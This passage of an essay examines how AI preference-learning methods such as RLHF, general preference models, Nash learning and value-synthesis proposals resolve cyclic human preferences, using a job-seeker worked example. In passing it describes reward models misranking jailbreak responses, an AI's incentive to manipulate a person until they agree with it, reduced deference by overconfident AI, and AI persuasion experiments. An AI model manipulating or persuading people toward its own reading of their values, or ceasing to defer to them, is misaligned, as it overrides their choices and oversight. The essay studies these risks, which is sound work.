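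The main reason to trust revisions is that people make them with more information, because they can now see the rule and the conflicting choices together. They also don't revise just because someone invites them to. When Benjamin and colleagues asked students to reconsider both consistent and inconsistent pairs of choices, the returning students changed 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs but only 1.9% of the consistent ones.

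In 46% of their explanations for revising an inconsistent pair, the students said they had made a mistake when they first chose. In another 38%, they said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and his co-authors take the second explanation to mean that deliberation helped people understand their preferences better, but we could just as well take it literally, as a change in what they wanted.

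The second session provides a further test of whether revising helps people to find preferences they already have. If it does, they should end both sessions with much the same choices. The sessions were a few weeks apart, and 68% of choices matched across them before any revisions and 72% after. Among students who saw the same sums of money both times, the proportion rose from 73% to 78%. These increases are probably not due to chance, but they are small. Inconsistencies within each session, between differently presented versions of a choice, fell much more, from 22% of the possible number before revisions to 8% after.

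The revisions were not necessarily arbitrary, since many of the options may have been nearly tied and tastes can change in a month. The students also weren't just obeying every rule the experimenters showed them, because they violated one requirement, which concerned paths the person had not taken, about as often after revising as before.

People may also use a rule to settle a difficult choice. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects wrote that the choices that conflicted with the rule had been the most troubling, and that all the revisions had followed the rule. The first choices of a person like this may not have misreported a preference, because the person had no firm one until the rule helped them form it. People seem to form preferences in a similar way during the choosing and pricing tasks in preference reversals.

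Revising a choice to fit a rule may not always reflect insight. In the online test of independence, Nielsen and Rehbeck also gave participants puzzles whose intuitive answers are wrong. Participants who scored below average changed their gambles to fit the rule in 36% of cases and dropped the rule in 17%. Those who scored above average changed their gambles in 27% of cases and dropped the rule in 30%. If people accepted independence because they had thought more carefully, we would expect the opposite pattern. However, this is only a correlation, and independence is one of the more complex rules.

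Whether a revision is a correction depends partly on whether the person can point to something she overlooked in her earlier choice. Someone who misread a sure amount, or did not notice that one gamble was better in every respect, can do this, but the job-seeker cannot. She is entitled to look at her cycle and decide on the ranking A, B, C, but to learn whether that decision reveals anything about her earlier preferences, we would have to show her the comparisons in different orders on different days. If she gave up her preference for C over A every time, it was probably the weakest of the three from the start, although she might still think she had most reason to keep it.

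## How AI methods turn inconsistent preferences into one ranking

People can notice an inconsistency and leave it unresolved, but most AI systems that learn from people's choices need a ranking. Chatbot developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the answers to fit a reward model, which gives each response a single score. They then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. Scores cannot reproduce a cycle, so if people's preferences form one, fitting the reward model repairs it, whether or not anyone intended that.

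### One score for each option

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each option x has a score s(x), and the probability that a person chooses x over y depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(x) − s(y)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Equivalently, the log odds of choosing x over y, the logarithm of P/(1 − P), are s(x) − s(y).

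For three options, the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must therefore add up to zero, because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves the converse, that if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons, some set of scores reproduces all the probabilities exactly. When someone usually chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, all three log odds are positive, so they can't add up to zero and no set of scores fits them. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative to RLHF, does not train a separate reward model but makes the same assumption about choices.

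### A worked example

Suppose the job-seeker is training an assistant to screen vacancies, some of which resemble job A, some job B and some job C. She compares 100 pairs of each kind. The details vary between vacancies, so she does not always answer the same way.

| Comparison | Her choices |
|---|---|
| A or B | A 65 times, B 35 times |
| B or C | B 95 times, C 5 times |
| C or A | C 60 times, A 40 times |

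Her majority choices form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. The log odds are 0.62, 2.94 and 0.41, which add up to 3.97 instead of zero. Her weakest preference is for C over A, and reversing it gives the ranking A, B, C. That ranking also conflicts with the fewest of her choices.

To fit the Bradley-Terry model, we find the scores that make her actual choices most probable. With these scores, the model always predicts as many wins for each option as it actually had. Job A won 65 + 40 = 105 times, job B won 35 + 95 = 130 times, and job C won 5 + 60 = 65 times. Dividing by 100 gives 1.05, 1.30 and 0.65.

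Let p be the predicted probability that she chooses A over B. Then:

1. A needs 1.05 wins in total, so the probability of A over C is 1.05 − p.
2. B needs 1.30 wins and gets 1 − p of them against A, so the probability of B over C is 0.30 + p.
3. The log odds of A over B and B over C must add up to those of A over C, so the odds must multiply: p/(1 − p) × (0.30 + p)/(0.70 − p) = (1.05 − p)/(p − 0.05).

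The solution is p ≈ 0.413. If we set C's score to 0, B's score is about 0.91 and A's is about 0.56.

| Preference | Her choices | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 65% | 41% |
| B over C | 95% | 71% |
| C over A | 60% | 36% |

The fitted Bradley-Terry ranking is B, A, C, so the two methods rank different jobs first using the same data. It also reverses two of her preferences, A over B and C over A, while the other method's ranking reverses only one.

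Job B comes first because it almost always beats job C, even though her direct comparisons favour A over B. The wins over C would be good indirect evidence that B's score was higher than A's if each job had a single underlying score and her choices varied only through noise, but those assumptions don't hold for a person whose preferences form a cycle. If she had given the same answer every time she compared a given pair, each job would have won 100 times, and the model would have given all three the same score.

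The ranking also depends on how often she compares each pair. We can keep the percentages the same and make one kind of comparison a tenth as common as the others:

| Rarer comparison | Fitted ranking | Preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | B, A, C | A over B, C over A |
| C or A | A, B, C | C over A |
| A or B | B, C, A | A over B |
| B or C | C, A, B | B over C |

The table shows all three minimal repairs. In the last row, the model reverses a preference that she expressed 95% of the time. Whoever chooses the questions can therefore change which job the model ranks first without changing how she answers any of them.

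### Hidden context and the Borda count

Ranking options by their average share of wins is a version of the Borda count, a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard preference learning ranks options in this order if all pairs are equally common. This is because an option with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so it has more predicted wins, and each option's predicted wins match its actual wins.

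They apply this result to hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the training data. It may be who answered, which criterion they used, or a passing lapse of judgement. A reward model averages over all of these. For example, someone may want an assistant to be brief by default but thorough on request. That person would look inconsistent only because the data left out whether they had asked for detail. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, found that people often draw distinctions like this when they describe what they want from AI, and that comparisons of two responses cannot capture them.

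The job-seeker's figures must have some other cause, because her three percentages add up to 220%. If she had followed a consistent ranking on each occasion, even a different one each time, at most two of her three preferences could have held at once, and the total could not have exceeded 200%. The Borda result still applies to her because it depends only on the number of wins.

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied hidden context in a public dataset in which people had judged half of the response pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They tested reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgements scored the harmful response above the safe one in 3.7% of cases, compared with 52.4% for a model trained only on the helpfulness judgements and 25.1% for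 one trained on both. Nobody had decided how much helpfulness should count against harm, so the mixture of training data determined it.

To address this, they trained models to output a range of possible scores for each response. A wide range can be a sign that the criteria conflict, and developers can then be cautious and judge the response by the low end of its range. In one version, this reduced the rate from 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. But using the low end is itself a rule for settling the conflict, since it favours responses that do not score badly on either criterion.

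The Borda count can also change a ranking that was already consistent. In an example from Xing, with percentages added here, a person chooses A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. These majority choices fit the ranking A, B, C. But B's win rates add up to 1.28 and A's to 1.20, so the model puts B first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count has a known weakness in that it can pass over an option that beats every other head to head.

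*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a proof by Xiao and others that RLHF does respect majority preferences if only one person judges each pair. This makes sense, because a narrow preference and an overwhelming one then both count as a single win. In the example above, A would have two wins, B one and C none.

Xing traces the problem to limited attention. A person may choose A over B only 60% of the time because the two are nearly equal, or because A is much better in a way that is hard to notice. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in value. Choices alone cannot distinguish them, but response times may help. In one experiment, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. However, this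 task tested perception and had a right answer for every unequal pair.

The practical importance of cycles is less clear. Xing analysed 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of language models from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models. The cyclic part, which no set of scores can represent, made up 4.2% of the pattern in the votes (measured by squared log odds), compared with 2.5% expected from chance. The excess was statistically significant but weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side. The votes came from many people and covered many prompts, so the cyclic part could reflect disagreement between voters, as in Condorcet's paradox, rather than anyone's inconsistency.

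### Methods that keep the cycle

Some researchers have replaced the single score with something that can represent a cycle. The general preference model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives each option a list of numbers. In the simplest version, the list has two numbers, which we can draw as an arrow from a central point. If the arrows for x and y are (x₁, x₂) and (y₁, y₂), the log odds of choosing x over y are x₁y₂ − x₂y₁. This is positive when the shortest turn from x's arrow to y's is anticlockwise.

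We can represent the job-seeker's cycle by pointing the arrows for A, B and C in directions 120 degrees apart, so that the shortest turns from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A are all anticlockwise. Arrows of length 0.31, 2.28 and 1.49 reproduce all three of her percentages. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every arrow has the same second number. The tips of the arrows then lie on a straight line, so the preferences can't form a cycle.

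Two numbers per option are not always enough. Suppose a fourth job beats all three of the others. The shortest turn from its arrow to each of theirs would have to be anticlockwise, which is impossible because their arrows are spread all the way round the circle. Zhang and colleagues prove that longer lists of numbers can represent any pattern of preferences. They also report that their model predicted cyclic preferences almost perfectly, while a Bradley-Terry model did no better than guessing. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) instead separates the transitive part of people's preferences from the cyclic part.

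A model that preserves the cycle describes the job-seeker more accurately, but an assistant still has to recommend something. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) propose choosing a strategy, possibly random, that no rival beats in head-to-head comparisons. They borrow the idea from game theory, where a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

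We can find the strategy for the job-seeker from how far each of her preferences exceeds 50%: 15 points for A over B, 45 for B over C and 10 for C over A. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The assistant should recommend A with probability 45/70 (about 64%), B with probability 10/70 (14%) and C with probability 15/70 (21%). Whichever job a rival suggested, she would prefer the assistant's recommendation half the time, counting a draw between identical jobs as half a win. Against job A, for example, the probability is 0.643 × 0.5 + 0.143 × 0.35 + 0.214 × 0.6 ≈ 0.5.

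Job B, which came first in the Bradley-Terry ranking, is now the least likely recommendation. Job A does well because it loses only to C, and that loss matters less because C loses heavily to B.

Munos and colleagues argue that such a mixture suits a population with diverse preferences. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size have preferences that together form a cycle. A reward model selects one response for everyone, and a tiny change in the groups' sizes changes which one. The Nash mixture still gives each response a probability of about a third. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) identifies this method with a voting rule called maximal lotteries, and RLHF with another called the Borda count.

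A lottery is less attractive for one person making one decision. If the assistant recommends job A and the job-seeker accepts it, she will still usually prefer job C. The method doesn't require treating any of her preferences as mistaken, but it leaves the choice to chance. It may suit her better for many small decisions, such as what to have for lunch, if she would be happy with some variety.

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a new training method on the general preference model, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the Nash approach to diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images.

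### Armstrong's procedure for one person

The methods above use a person's choices as data, but not the person's opinion of those choices. In the LessWrong post *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong sets out a more ambitious procedure, in which an AI would turn all of one person's contradictory values into a single reward function. Armstrong aims for an adequate result rather than an elegant one. The reward function should not lead to outcomes that are disastrous by the person's current values, and any strong value should have a strong influence on the function unless the person's other values firmly oppose that value.

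The AI first lists statements that the person might agree with, such as "I like eating bacon" and "I want to keep slim". It gives each statement a weight from 0 to 100, according to how strongly the person accepts it. Each statement also has a score from −1 to 1 for how strongly it opposes or supports a particular goal. To find how much a goal counts, the AI multiplies each statement's weight by its score for that goal and adds up the results.

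Suppose the statement about bacon has a weight of 60, the one about slimness has a weight of 40, and each fully endorses its own goal. The AI would then maximise 60 times the person's enjoyment of bacon plus 40 times their slimness. If the person also thinks "I'm not worried about my weight", with a weight of 30, that thought counts against slimness and reduces the goal's weight from 40 to 10. A stronger version of the thought could reduce it to zero but no further, because not caring about being slim is different from wanting to be fat.

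The resulting ranking cannot contain a cycle, because every outcome gets a single total. To apply the procedure to the job-seeker, the AI would need to know how much better one job is than another on each criterion and how to compare a rise in pay with an extra free afternoon, and her own rule doesn't use either piece of information.

The main difficulty is finding the weights. Armstrong suggests that the AI could infer them from what people do and how they feel about it. Someone who sometimes eats bacon, feels ashamed afterwards and takes steps to avoid temptation evidently values both eating bacon and staying slim. People may also have no view on a question yet. Armstrong's example is liposuction, which would let this person do both. They might oppose it if a description began "lazy people can cheat by", but accept it if the description began "efficient people can optimise by".

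In such cases, the AI would predict how much weight the person would give the value in various possible futures, and take the average. Armstrong includes only futures in which the person thinks about the question and the AI does not unduly influence the answer. He acknowledges that defining these futures is vitally important and that he has not yet done so. Until they are defined, the procedure does not determine how much weight to give the person's view on liposuction.

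People also have values about their values, such as "short-term values are less important", which would reduce the weight of eating bacon. These values can refer to each other in a circle, and the outcome then depends on which one the AI considers first. Armstrong proposes calculating the weights for every possible order and averaging them, so that the order no longer matters. If three values of equal weight oppose each other equally in a circle, they end up with equal weights.

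Averaging creates its own problems. If a person's future weight for a value is equally likely to be 0 or 10, the AI will use 5, which the person will never hold. If the person wants to agree with the AI about their values, the AI has a reason to manipulate them until they do. Some people would reject any answer the AI gave because they dislike being told what they want. Armstrong leaves these problems open.

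One commenter said that there were countless ways to formalise human values, and that the post did not explain its choices well enough for anyone to evaluate them. Armstrong replied that not all of the choices had deep philosophical justifications, and that he was relying on each person's own higher-order values to justify the result. But the procedure has to measure and combine those higher-order values too, using the same rules the commenter was asking about.

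Another commenter imagined a man called John who sleeps, picks flowers or kills cats according to a random generator. The commenter asked whether the AI would notice that John has no values or invent some to explain what he does. Armstrong answered that nobody can infer an irrational agent's values without making assumptions. The AI would have to use the assumptions most people share, and it would probably mistake John for a normal person who had gone crazy. Armstrong found it encouraging that people largely agree about what counts as irrational, for example that they are less rational when drunk. That agreement would help with choices almost everyone would call mistakes, but it does not extend to the job-seeker's cycle.

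### Preferences that change between sessions

All these methods need stable data or a way to interpret changes in the data. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) tested how stable people's moral choices are by asking participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including the patient's number of dependent children, the years of life they would gain, their past drinking and their time on the waiting list.

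Participants completed up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, over as much as two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features arranged differently each time. The analysis covered the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

When participants saw the same comparison repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. Their answers were least stable when each patient had several advantages over the other. Participants who considered more features also changed their answers more often.

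The researchers then fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session and checked how far the models agreed. Agreement declined slightly as the gap between sessions grew. They also divided the participants at the median on both measures of stability:

| Answers to repeated comparisons | Models from different sessions | People |
|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 |
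| Less stable | More stable | 55 |
| Less stable | Less stable | 153 |

Both groups with more stable answers relied on fewer features over time. The group that was less stable on both measures kept using many features but changed how much weight it gave each one.

These differences affected how well AI models could predict people's choices. Separate Bradley-Terry models trained on each person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's answers together. For the least stable group, a model trained on one session also tended to become less accurate in later sessions.

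The participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions, and a person can change an answer between sessions without having inconsistent preferences. But a model that pools the sessions treats a change of mind, a lapse of attention and a near-tie all as evidence of a small difference in value.

Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI should follow a person's earlier preferences, the later ones, some combination or neither. They think the answer depends on why the preferences changed, which their data do not show. For example, if a participant came to rely on fewer features because she was tired, her earlier answers deserve more weight, but if she had worked out which features mattered to her, her later answers do.

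## Whether an AI that settles the conflict chooses its own target

Suppose the job-seeker is tired of deliberating and tells an AI assistant to accept whichever of her three offers best suits her values. The assistant accepts job A. Its designers could say that it served her values, since one repair of her cycle puts A first. But they could have said the same if it had accepted B or C. We can state the worry as an argument:

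1. Several repairs fit the person's values equally well.
2. Neither consistency nor evidence about the person selects one of them.
3. The AI acts on one of them.
4. So something other than the person's values made the selection, most likely the AI or its designers.

An AI system's target is what its designers build it to promote or respect on a person's behalf. If the argument works, the job-seeker's values did not fully determine the assistant's target.

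### Where the premises hold

Premise 1 is true of the job-seeker, but many conflicts are not tied in this way. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes a man named Fred who decides to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and someone has to stop him, but Fred's real motive is hatred. He believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan. Fred's values conflict, but most of them favour the same repair, so an AI that refuses to help him with the murder has not invented a target for him.

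It is hard to say how common ties are. More than half of the set-ups that Freivogel and Cacean tested had several best outcomes, but they were testing a formal model, not people.

Premise 2 depends on what counts as evidence. Choices alone are consistent with many accounts of what a person values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even if we favour simpler explanations of behaviour, we cannot rule out that people are trying to satisfy their preferences as little as possible. We reject that explanation because of what we already assume about people.

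A person's reasons can narrow the choice further. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a ranking does not record the reasons behind it, such as a person prioritising her health in order to be there for her children. Suppose the job-seeker explains that she cares about pay only because she needs to cover her rent, and all three jobs pay enough for that. Pay then drops out of the comparison. Job C is better than job A on both free time and meaning, so she has no reason left to take A. This removes the cycle without the assistant having to select a repair. But B still offers more free time and less meaning than C, so her reasons do not yet settle which of those two she should take.

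Edelman and colleagues also warn that attempts such as Bernheim and Rangel's to clean up people's preferences rely on outside judgements, for example about how much information a person needs. This supports premise 2 when the person has no view about such standards either.

Even where all the premises hold, saying that the AI "chooses" can be misleading. When we fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the job-seeker's answers, the top-ranked job depended on how often she had compared each pair, a result that nobody need have intended. In other systems, the designers knowingly make the choice. Armstrong has proposed having the AI do most of the work of inferring preferences, but people would still have to supply the right assumptions, definitions and method of synthesis, according to the notes to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart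 Armstrong* (2019).

### Letting her own reflection decide

One reply to premise 2 is that the person's own way of thinking can determine which value to change, even if her present values cannot. Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. He called this humanity's coherent extrapolated volition.

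The simplest case again involves Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition is to have box B, since he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

Yudkowsky calls an inconsistent volition "muddled". His example is someone who wouldn't want a banana if they got one tomorrow, but would complain if they didn't get one. The job-seeker is in a similar position, whichever job she takes. More knowledge or thought might clear up the muddle. If she would settle on A, B, C however she reflected, she has selected the repair and premise 2 is false. If she would remain too muddled, Yudkowsky's AI "does not guess". It leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or it suspends its work or shuts down, so premise 3 is false.

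This is a good answer if "how she would reflect" has a definite meaning. But suppose she reflects by settling two comparisons and then using transitivity to work out the third:

- If she starts with A against B, and then B against C, she ends with A, B, C.
- If she starts with B against C, and then C against A, she ends with B, C, A.
- If she starts with C against A, and then A against B, she ends with C, A, B.

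An AI that simulates her reflection has to start somewhere, and in this case the starting point determines the result. A commenter on LessWrong raised a similar problem with the idea of "knowing more". Nobody can take in all the facts, so the AI has to choose which ones to present and in what order. A person might care more about others after a hundred heartwarming stories than after a hundred stories about cruelty, which might even make them care less than before.

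Yudkowsky anticipated part of this objection. His AI would first ask which of his desires Fred wants it to consider, and it could eventually replace its whole method with one that people preferred. But it needs an initial method to find out what they prefer. Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final methods, each best by its own criterion. He also accepts that the programmers' choices could make a huge difference, and writes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He would be content with any of the final methods, as long as the resulting world was a good place to live.

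Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong CEVed to death*, doubts that we should trust a change in values even when the person endorses every step. He imagines a version of himself who wants to be more altruistic and so extends his concern to all humans equally, then to all sentient creatures, then to all living things, and finally to objects. Since living things keep destroying other things he now values, he ends up wanting to destroy all life. The real Armstrong says he would want his initial values to prevail if they conflicted this badly with the final ones. He gives the final values no credit for developing from his own, because torture could also make him accept almost any values.

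In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky imagined showing this sequence to an AI as an example of what it should not do. The AI asks which step was the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. One commenter thought the first step was a mistake because "more altruistic" was too vague, while another objected only to the last.

Armstrong's example has the same structure as the conflicts it was supposed to resolve. He finds each step acceptable and the end point unacceptable, and these judgements cannot all be right. The conflict does not show whether he should accept the end point or reject a step, or which step to reject. Another commenter compared him to a white man in the eighteenth century who opposes rights for black people because the next step would be rights for women. That man also dislikes where the argument leads, but he is wrong to reject its conclusion.

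A third commenter suggested treating each change of values as an action that the person's current values must approve, taking all its consequences into account. This would have stopped Armstrong's slide, but it would also stop a committed racist from ever improving. As a compromise, the commenter proposed letting extrapolated values move only two or three steps away from the current ones, though somebody would have to choose that limit.

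Reflection may also have far fewer end points than starting points. Armstrong suggested that the process of reflection would then determine the outcome more than the person's initial values did. A reader replied that most searches for a good solution have fewer acceptable end points than starting points, which seems right. For example, two people with different values might both come to see that slavery is wrong. It is more troubling if one person could reach several end points from the same start, because then something other than her values determines where she ends up.

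### Asking her

The assistant could avoid simulating the job-seeker's reflection by asking her what she wants. This respects her more than any guess would, and it solves the problem if she has a settled answer. But she may not have one, and then the assistant's questions can influence what she decides.

The assistant first has to decide what to ask. Edelman and colleagues note that there are infinitely many possible comparisons, so anyone trying to learn a person's values can pick useful comparisons only with some idea of what values are like. To find out whether someone values integrity, for example, we might ask whether she would tell a painful truth or keep a promise under pressure. Asking the job-seeker "Would you rather have A or C?" prompts her to apply her usual rule and pick C, while asking "How much less could you afford to earn?" draws her attention to the one criterion on which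 A is better.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews further evidence that people construct preferences while answering questions. People judge a medical treatment more favourably when they read how many patients survive than when they read how many die, even though the numbers are equivalent. They also tend to like an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. The order in which people read moral cases also affects their judgments, even if they are philosophers. The assistant's questions may therefore influence people most when their preferences are weak or uncertain, which is also when it most needs to ask.

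The answers an AI accepts matter too. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider a person who must choose between two options she finds incomparable. She may pick at random and choose differently next time, and they prove that she will then look irrational to the AI. Earlier work on the same kind of model found that an AI has less incentive to defer to a person if it is too certain of what she wants and regards her as irrational. So an assistant that does not accept "I can't say" may wrongly conclude that it should stop asking.

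### How far a conversation can move people

An assistant that explains the options at length could have a larger effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how far an AI instructed to persuade can change people's minds. In the first of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had researched the issues in advance and could earn bonuses. The debaters moved ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

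Most of the advantage seems to come from how much information the AI provides. It wrote 294 words per reply on average, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited an AI to the length and speed of human replies, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it and studied its methods. Those debaters still moved people by 9.7 points, so shorter replies would reduce an assistant's influence but not remove it. Participants were also poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both were about equally persuasive.

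When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a person can make a lasting decision before the effect fades. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity after the conversation. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating, but the charity had already received the money. The job-seeker might likewise accept a job during the conversation and regret it months later.

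These experiments show that designers can't assume a person's answer is independent of the conversation that led to it. They don't show that an AI will sway someone whenever it asks about her values, because the AI was arguing for a particular conclusion about public policy or charity, and an assistant could aim for balance instead. The assistant could check whether it is influencing the job-seeker by asking again on another day, in a different order and with less commentary. If she gives the same answer each time, we have good reason to regard the choice as hers, but if her answer keeps changing with the questions, the way the assistant asks is determining her choice.

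### Acting only where the repairs agree

Another option is to act only on what every repair has in common. Suppose a fourth employer offers job D, which has worse pay, less free time and less meaningful work than any of the other three. The job-seeker prefers A, B and C to D, and none of the minimal repairs changes this:

| Preference she reverses | Ranking of the four jobs |
|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C, D |
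| A over B | B, C, A, D |
| B over C | C, A, B, D |

The assistant can turn down job D without deciding which repair is right. It can't choose among the other three jobs this way, because no two of them are in the same order in all three rankings. Going by the majority for each pair doesn't help either, because two rankings put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, which is her original cycle.

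Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* similarly limits the AI to wishes that most existing people would predictably share after extrapolation. Nearly everyone might agree, for example, that they don't want an AI to turn them into paperclips. In Yudkowsky's original essay, preventing something also requires less agreement than bringing it about. He later decided that this rule might not belong in the initial design, because it could make it too hard for people to change what the programmers had set up.

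Someone still has to decide which kinds of repair to consider. Suppose job D had the best pay but was still the worst on the other two criteria. The job-seeker would still prefer A, B and C to D, since each is better on two of the three criteria. If we repair her cycle by reversing one of her preferences, D stays last. But if we repair it by letting pay alone decide the ranking, D comes first. With only three jobs, these two kinds of repair gave the same rankings. Adding D makes the rankings differ, so the assistant can reject D on her behalf only if its designers have ruled out the second kind of repair.

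### Selecting within limits

Job D also shows the difference between an AI that could adopt any target and one that selects a target within limits set by the person's values. There are 24 ways to rank four jobs. If D is worst on every criterion, only three of these rankings preserve all but one of the job-seeker's preferences. Under the rule of making the smallest change, her values therefore rule out the other 21, and the assistant selects from these three. An assistant that puts D first because D's employer has paid for the recommendation ignores those limits.

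AI systems do not always stay within such limits. For example, the Bradley-Terry model's ranking of B, A, C is not one of the three minimal repairs.

Even within the limits, which repair the AI selects can matter a great deal. In the example of the drowning child, one minimal repair requires people to help both children, and another allows them to let even the nearby one drown. An AI that moved someone from the first repair to the second would change what she does when a life is at stake, even though both repairs use only claims she already accepted.

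The number of people who use the same system also matters. A friend who picks job A for the job-seeker affects one person. If a million people have her cycle and use an assistant that always resolves it in favour of pay, they will all take the better-paid job and give up free time or meaningful work. Each of them could say that the result fits her values, but the designers would have changed how a million people live. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a related concern about persuasion. Even if everyone has equal access to the best systems, the companies that build them could gain influence by deciding what their models will argue for.

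### Giving each repair some weight

The assistant could also hedge by giving each repair a weight, scoring each job under each repair, and accepting the job with the best weighted average. Suppose a job scores 1 for first place, *m* for second and 0 for last. Each job comes first under one repair, second under another and last under the third, so with equal weights they all average (1 + *m*)/3 and the assistant has no reason to pick one over another.

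Unequal weights break the tie. Suppose the ranking A, B, C has a weight of 40%, B, C, A has 35%, and C, A, B has 25%. The scores are then:

- Job A: 0.40 + 0.25*m*
- Job B: 0.35 + 0.40*m*
- Job C: 0.25 + 0.35*m*

If second place is worth 0.2, job A wins with 0.45 against 0.43 for job B, but if it is worth 0.5, job B wins with 0.55 against about 0.53. So the designers have to decide how much weight each repair gets and how good a second-best job is, and they can't get either answer from the job-seeker's two-out-of-three rule.

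The weights would not be arbitrary if they measured something about her, such as how likely she is to adopt each repair after thinking it over. But the designers could misjudge these likelihoods, which might also depend on which comparison she considers first. Armstrong's procedure has a similar gap, because it averages over possible futures that he has not yet defined.

Hedging works better when the person can divide what she is choosing. Someone torn between work, exercise and seeing friends can spend part of her week on each, but the job-seeker has to take one job.

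### Serving a role instead of a ranking

All these methods assume that an AI should satisfy a person's preferences as far as possible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question this assumption, arguing that it is unclear what it means when her preferences change or conflict across contexts. They suggest instead that an AI should meet standards appropriate to its role, such as the ideal of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on these standards.

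On this view, the assistant can have a target without ranking the three jobs. A good careers adviser who noticed the job-seeker's cycle would point it out, ask about her reasons and make sure she knew the deadlines, but would not usually accept an offer for her. If she insisted that the adviser pick a job, the adviser could do so and say that it was a judgement call.

The standards would not come from the job-seeker's values alone, so this approach partly concedes the argument. But having people agree on how an assistant should behave differs in an important way from letting a hidden tie-breaking rule decide which job a person takes, because people can read the agreed standard and object to it.

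Such standards are now mostly written documents. Edelman and colleagues mention OpenAI's Model Spec and constitutional AI, a method of training a model with a list of written principles. They object that these texts don't specify what values are or how they fit together, and rely on the language model to interpret them. If a document requires a model to respect what users want but doesn't explain what to do when a user's wants conflict, the model's training will determine what it does.

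Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?*, describe a user who asks a model to summarize the morning's emails and, for privacy, to leave out the senders' names. The user then asks who sent the email about a deadline. Tang and colleagues say the model has to choose between the two instructions, and that its choice will depend on implicit priorities, such as whether recent instructions count for more. The user may simply have made an exception, in which case nothing is inconsistent. But a model that gives the name and one that refuses have interpreted the same user differently.

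A model's priorities can be represented as a graph, with an arrow from one instruction or value to another if the model favours the first in a given context. The arrows can change from one context to another, and they can form a cycle. An AI that is supposed to resolve a cycle in a person's values may therefore have a cycle in its own priorities.

### Leaving the conflict alone

The remaining option is for the assistant to do nothing about the cycle, since the job-seeker may be the one who should settle it. Yudkowsky doubts that there is one grand theory of ethics to discover, and says that people may have to answer some questions by deciding. If so, an AI cannot find those answers in a person's extrapolated volition before the person has decided.

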